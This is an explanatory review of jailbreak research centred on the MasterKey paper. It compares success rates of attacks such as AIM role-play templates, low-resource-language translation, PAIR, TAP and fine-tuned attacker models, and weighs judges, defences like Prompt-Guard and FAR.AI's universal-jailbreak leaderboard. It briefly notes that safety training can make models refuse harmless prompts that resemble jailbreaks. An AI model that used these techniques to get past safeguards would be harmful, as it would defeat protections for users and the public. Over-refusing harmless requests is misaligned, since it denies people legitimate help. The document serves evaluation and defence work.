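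A loose definition would do less harm if it raised every score equally, since the comparisons would survive. Whether it does seems to depend on what is being compared. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, 

a preprint from May 2026, a permissive judge based on keywords and a stricter one based on a language model gave different success rates for 79 models but ranked the models much alike (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means the same order). That supports MasterKey's comparisons between chatbots.

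Rankings of attacks are less stable. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic ranked first, with a success rate of 96.0%, when they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success. It ranked last, with 2.7%, under a rubric that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was. Of the 50 final responses they read, 31 had merely translated the request back into English. MasterKey's main claim is also a ranking of attacks, since it compares prompts from different writers.

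Still, there are good reasons for the team's choice. A usage policy forbids certain answers whether or not they are accurate, and the conference slides say that one of the project's goals is to check whether a model complies with regulations. For hateful or adult material, the harm lies largely in the text itself, so there may be no correct answer to check against. A strict standard can also make an incompetent model look safe. Huang and colleagues found that smaller models sometimes had lower success rates than larger ones because they couldn't follow complicated jailbreak prompts. A chatbot that tries to explain a crime and gets it wrong has still failed to refuse, and a more capable successor might get it right.

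Strict judges also make mistakes. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a combination of three automated evaluators agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 examples but missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks. In Bin Safi's study, human annotators measured 27.1% compliance in the first model's responses, while the reference grader measured 16.5% in the same responses. The language model behind a judge also matters. Huang and colleagues found that StrongREJECT, a well-known rubric, caught only about a quarter of the real successes. But when Mu ran it with a different model on the same dataset, it ranked second of six evaluators, with 93.0% accuracy.

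Bin Safi recommends reporting the compliance rate alongside the non-refusal rate. If Deng and colleagues had done this for even a few hundred responses per chatbot, readers could have told how many of MasterKey's successes were usable answers.

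## Later tests of the method and the robustness of chatbots in 2026

Deng and colleagues compared their trained model only with known prompts and with rewordings by general-purpose models. Meanwhile, other teams were building automated attacks with different requirements. MasterKey and AdvPrompter (2024) need a language model that the attacker has already fine-tuned to write prompts. PAIR and TAP (both 2023) need repeated feedback from the target, because a second model uses each answer to improve the next prompt. GCG (2023) needs access to the target's internals to calculate what added text would make a forbidden answer more likely.

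### An independent retest

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested MasterKey and 16 other attacks on nine models, using 160 forbidden questions, ten in each of 16 categories. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers and agreed with human labels on about 95% of a sample of 640.

The MasterKey code wasn't available, so the team could not run the fine-tuned model. Instead, they had GPT-4 rewrite AIM, one of the most popular role-play prompts on Jailbreak Chat, using material printed in the MasterKey paper. This tests the paper's hand-made template more than its training. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each approach succeeded.

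| Model | Plain question | AIM | MasterKey rewrite of AIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | 52 | 99 | 88 |
| ChatGLM3 | 38 | 93 | 82 |
| Llama 2 | 31 | 13 | 11 |
| Llama 3 | 39 | 0 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 44 | 99 | 90 |
| GPT-4 | 38 | 62 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 100 | 95 |
| PaLM 2 | 47 | 88 | 76 |
| Average | 42 | 62 | 56 |

On seven of the nine models, the rewrite did worse than AIM, the prompt it started from. AIM already scored 99% or 100% on three of them, leaving the rewrite almost no room to improve, but the rewrite also did worse on GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Evidently, rewording a known prompt doesn't by itself make it stronger. The retest is much less informative about MasterKey's reward stage, and it didn't include Bard or Bing Chat, where MasterKey had gained most.

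Twelve of the attacks ran on all nine models, and MasterKey ranked seventh among those twelve. The other five attacks needed access to the target model's internals or settings, so they ran only on the five open models.

On the three Llama models, both AIM and its rewrite did worse than asking the question directly. Chu and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to recognise such prompts and refused them regardless of the question they contained.

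The scores are far higher than MasterKey's own, at 54% on GPT-4 compared with 14.5% in the original study. This is probably partly because AIM is a single popular prompt, while the original figure averages 850 variants, many of which never worked. The questions were also easier, as the models answered most of them without any jailbreak in six of the 16 categories, including political campaigning and adult content. In the other ten, they answered only about 15% without one.

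The PaLM 2 results offer some evidence about why the known prompts failed on Bard in 2023. AIM, which circulated as a ChatGPT prompt, succeeded on 88% of questions when the team sent it directly to PaLM 2, a Google model from the same year. This makes it somewhat more likely that Bard had an extra defence, and less likely that the prompts simply didn't suit Google's models. But AIM is only one prompt, and the two other known prompts in the study scored 61% and 54% on PaLM 2, not far above the 47% for plain questions.

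### How the attacks fared against defences

Chu and colleagues also tested eight defences that a provider can add around a model. Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta that checks prompts for signs of a jailbreak, was among the most effective against MasterKey. The table shows average success rates in percent for five of the attacks. LAA, the most successful attack in the study, also starts from a hand-written template.

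| Attack | No added defence | Prompt-Guard | All eight defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MasterKey | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| AIM | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| LAA | 87 | 0 | 0 |
| PAIR | 64 | 56 | 16 |
| TAP | 65 | 59 | 19 |

The researchers attribute the difference to where the prompts come from. MasterKey, AIM and LAA all rely on a few templates, and the resulting prompts resemble each other and look unlike ordinary messages. PAIR and TAP write more natural and varied prompts, which are harder for a classifier to recognise. If this is right, MasterKey's weakness comes from its basic approach of rewording known prompts, and better training might not fix it.

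OpenAI's moderation tool and a filter for text to which a language model assigns low probability did not reduce MasterKey's success rate, which stayed at 56%. The study measured the success rate and the share of prompts that get past each defence, but not how many harmless prompts the defences block. A provider would want to know that before switching on all eight.

From January to August 2024, the team repeated the black-box attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. After OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 in mid-February, every attack except PAIR became less successful on it, while results on GPT-4 changed little over the whole period. NTU had said in a news release that a model like MasterKey could keep producing working prompts after developers fixed their chatbots. The drop on GPT-3.5 is mild evidence against that claim, but a fair test would have to use the trained model and let it learn from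 the new refusals.

### Later fine-tuned attackers

Two later projects fine-tuned their own attack models and reported success rates well above MasterKey's 21.58%. *KDA* (Liang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) started from Vicuna-13B, as MasterKey had. Its attacker succeeded on 80.5% of questions with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 64.0% with GPT-4 Turbo, but only 4.5% with Anthropic's Claude 2.1. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (Ntais, 2025) fine-tuned the smaller Mistral-7B, which succeeded on 81.0% of questions with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, 79.5% with Llama 3, 66.5% with GPT-4 and 33.0% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

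None of these figures is comparable with 21.58%. KDA could send up to 120 queries per question, and one success was enough. If each query had an independent 1% chance of working, MasterKey's way of counting would give a success rate of 1%, while KDA's would give 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%. Real attempts on the same question aren't independent, so the true effect is probably smaller, but it is still large.

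The choice of questions also affects the score. With GPT-4 Turbo, KDA scored 64.0% on a set of 200 questions. On another set of 50, it scored 88.0% with a quarter of the queries, though Liang and colleagues also chose the style of prompt slightly differently for that set.

Ntais allowed one attempt per question, which is closer to MasterKey's way of counting. But his attacker wrote a new prompt for each question, whereas each MasterKey prompt had to work for many questions. Ntais tested on 200 questions that he had kept out of training, a precaution that the MasterKey paper doesn't describe. It may not have helped much, because the test questions and most of the training questions came from AdvBench, a standard collection that repeats topics, so the two sets may be similar. Chu and colleagues counted 24 requests about bombs in AdvBench.

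Ntais also counted some attacks as successful when Llama 3 wrote a harmful answer and a filter then replaced it with a refusal, because an attacker could read the text as it appeared. These attacks would be failures if judged by the final reply alone. Counting attacks this way could have changed MasterKey's results on Bard and Bing Chat, if their filters really did stop answers partway through.

### Thirty attacks under one protocol

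A fair ranking requires the same questions, target models and judge for every attack. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that turns jailbreak papers into working code. The team used it to reproduce 30 attacks, first running each one under conditions close to those in its own paper. The new success rates differed from the published ones by 5.7 percentage points on average. Some were higher and others lower, so the mean difference was only +0.26 points. That figure slightly overstates the system's accuracy, because the team gave an extra round of repairs to reproductions that fell more than ten points short but not to those that scored too high.

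Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench questions and GPT-4o as the judge. The 30 include PAIR and TAP but not MasterKey. Fang and colleagues accepted only papers with results on AdvBench or one other standard set, and the MasterKey team had written its own questions. MasterKey's trained model can't be ranked against the 30 without a rerun on shared questions.

Success rates vary widely with the target model. TAP's published success rate on GPT-4o was 94%, and the reproduction got 86%, but TAP never succeeded on GPT-5.1. Another attack worked in 94% of attempts on GPT-5.1 but in none on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. All 30 attacks succeeded at least half the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so a high score on that model, like the one that raised MasterKey's average, is weak evidence that an attack is strong.

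Fang and colleagues also measured how having an attack's original code, which the earlier retest of MasterKey lacked, affects its success rate. Across five attacks, access to the code raised the average success rate from 66.5% to 86.3%. An attack based on a simple template gained about 5 percentage points, and the largest gain was 49. MasterKey's finished prompts are templates, so the missing code may not have lowered their success rate much in the retest, but the missing trained model is a bigger problem.

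### How well models resist jailbreaks in 2026

The best-defended models of 2026 resist known techniques far better than the chatbots of 2023 did, but the protection is uneven. The *AI Security Leaderboard* covers flagship models that the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested in June and July. The testers randomly combined 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, into 1,000 attacks. An experienced tester chose another 500 combinations that were likely to work.

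FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the questions in at least one of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks. The table shows how many universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found.

| Model | Random combinations (of 1,000) | Expert's combinations (of 500) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
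| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The organisation estimates that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also found no universal jailbreaks on the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Newer models weren't always safer. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four fields.

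Universal jailbreaks may exist even where this table shows a zero. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, up to about 0.3% of all possible combinations could still work (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The techniques allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The automated judges also missed some real successes, and an attack that worked on half the questions wouldn't have counted.

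FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's answers, as PAIR and TAP do, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. It says such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Prompts from a trained model like MasterKey would fit the test's rules if the model wrote them without seeing the target's answers.

He and Li (2026), in *For Research Purpose Only*, report a new attack with success rates of 72% to 86% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These results are consistent with the leaderboard, because the GPT and Claude models were older than the ones FAR.AI tested, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in both studies. He and Li also took their questions from general collections that include topics such as harassment and copyright, while FAR.AI tested weapons and cyberattacks, where it says developers have worked hardest on safeguards.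 A model that resists jailbreaks on biological weapons may be much easier to jailbreak on other subjects.

Both studies used mainly commercial services. Open-weight models differ because anyone can download them and run them without an external filter. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 harmful prompts, first unchanged and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Across the 11 techniques in their results, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

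The average rise was modest, but it differed sharply by model size. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had a rise of about 21 percentage points. If the overall average gives each model equal weight, the five larger models had almost no rise on average. Three of these gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, much as the Llama models had in the earlier retest. Maple and colleagues warn that such a result could mean that a model is robust, but also that it failed to understand the rewritten prompt or tends to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak.

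Role play and reusable templates, the kinds of attack that MasterKey reworded, were among the most effective. The benchmark covers only single messages. Eight models are too few for a firm conclusion about the effect of model size. The benchmark's automated judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe, so the percentages may be too high.

### The team's recommendations and present defences

Deng and colleagues recommended stronger safety training, checks on users' prompts, analysis of context and automated stress testing. All four have close counterparts in current practice, but that alone doesn't show that providers were following the paper.

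Of the paper's recommendations, checks on prompts are the easiest to trace. Microsoft had described its own in April 2023, three months before the first version of the paper. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in 2025, check both prompts and answers. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. The rules allow harmless questions on the same subjects as harmful ones, so the classifiers also come close to the recommendation about context. They resemble what Deng and colleagues asked for, but filters of this general kind were already in use when the paper appeared.

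The advice was sound, at least for the kind of attack the team had built. Prompt-Guard, which checks only prompts, stopped every MasterKey prompt in the 2025 retest. It would have protected poorly against PAIR or TAP, which is a good reason to combine defences. The *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends screening prompts, answers and the reasoning a model writes before answering, by reading the text or monitoring activity inside the network. According to FAR.AI, several developers already use the defences needed to meet its minimum standard.

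Safety training was also well established by 2023. Chu and colleagues trace training on human feedback, and deliberate attempts to break models before release, to papers from 2021 and 2022. Stronger training can also teach a model to reject prompts that resemble jailbreaks even when the request is harmless, a drawback the recommendation doesn't address. Maple and colleagues therefore advise reading safety scores together with measures of what a model can do.

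FAR.AI's approach to stress testing has much in common with MasterKey's. It adapts published techniques instead of copying prompts word for word, because providers tend to block the exact versions that circulate. The MasterKey team trained a model to reword prompts for the same reason. FAR.AI, however, gets its variety by combining many techniques, which is a better way to find weaknesses that no single known prompt would expose.

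There is firmer evidence that MasterKey influenced research than that it influenced defences. Chu and colleagues treated it as one of two examples of attacks that use a fine-tuned model, and rebuilt part of it from the paper. Still, its influence on research is easy to overstate. KDA uses the same starting model for much the same purpose, but when Liang and colleagues compare KDA with earlier trained attackers, they discuss AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter, not MasterKey.
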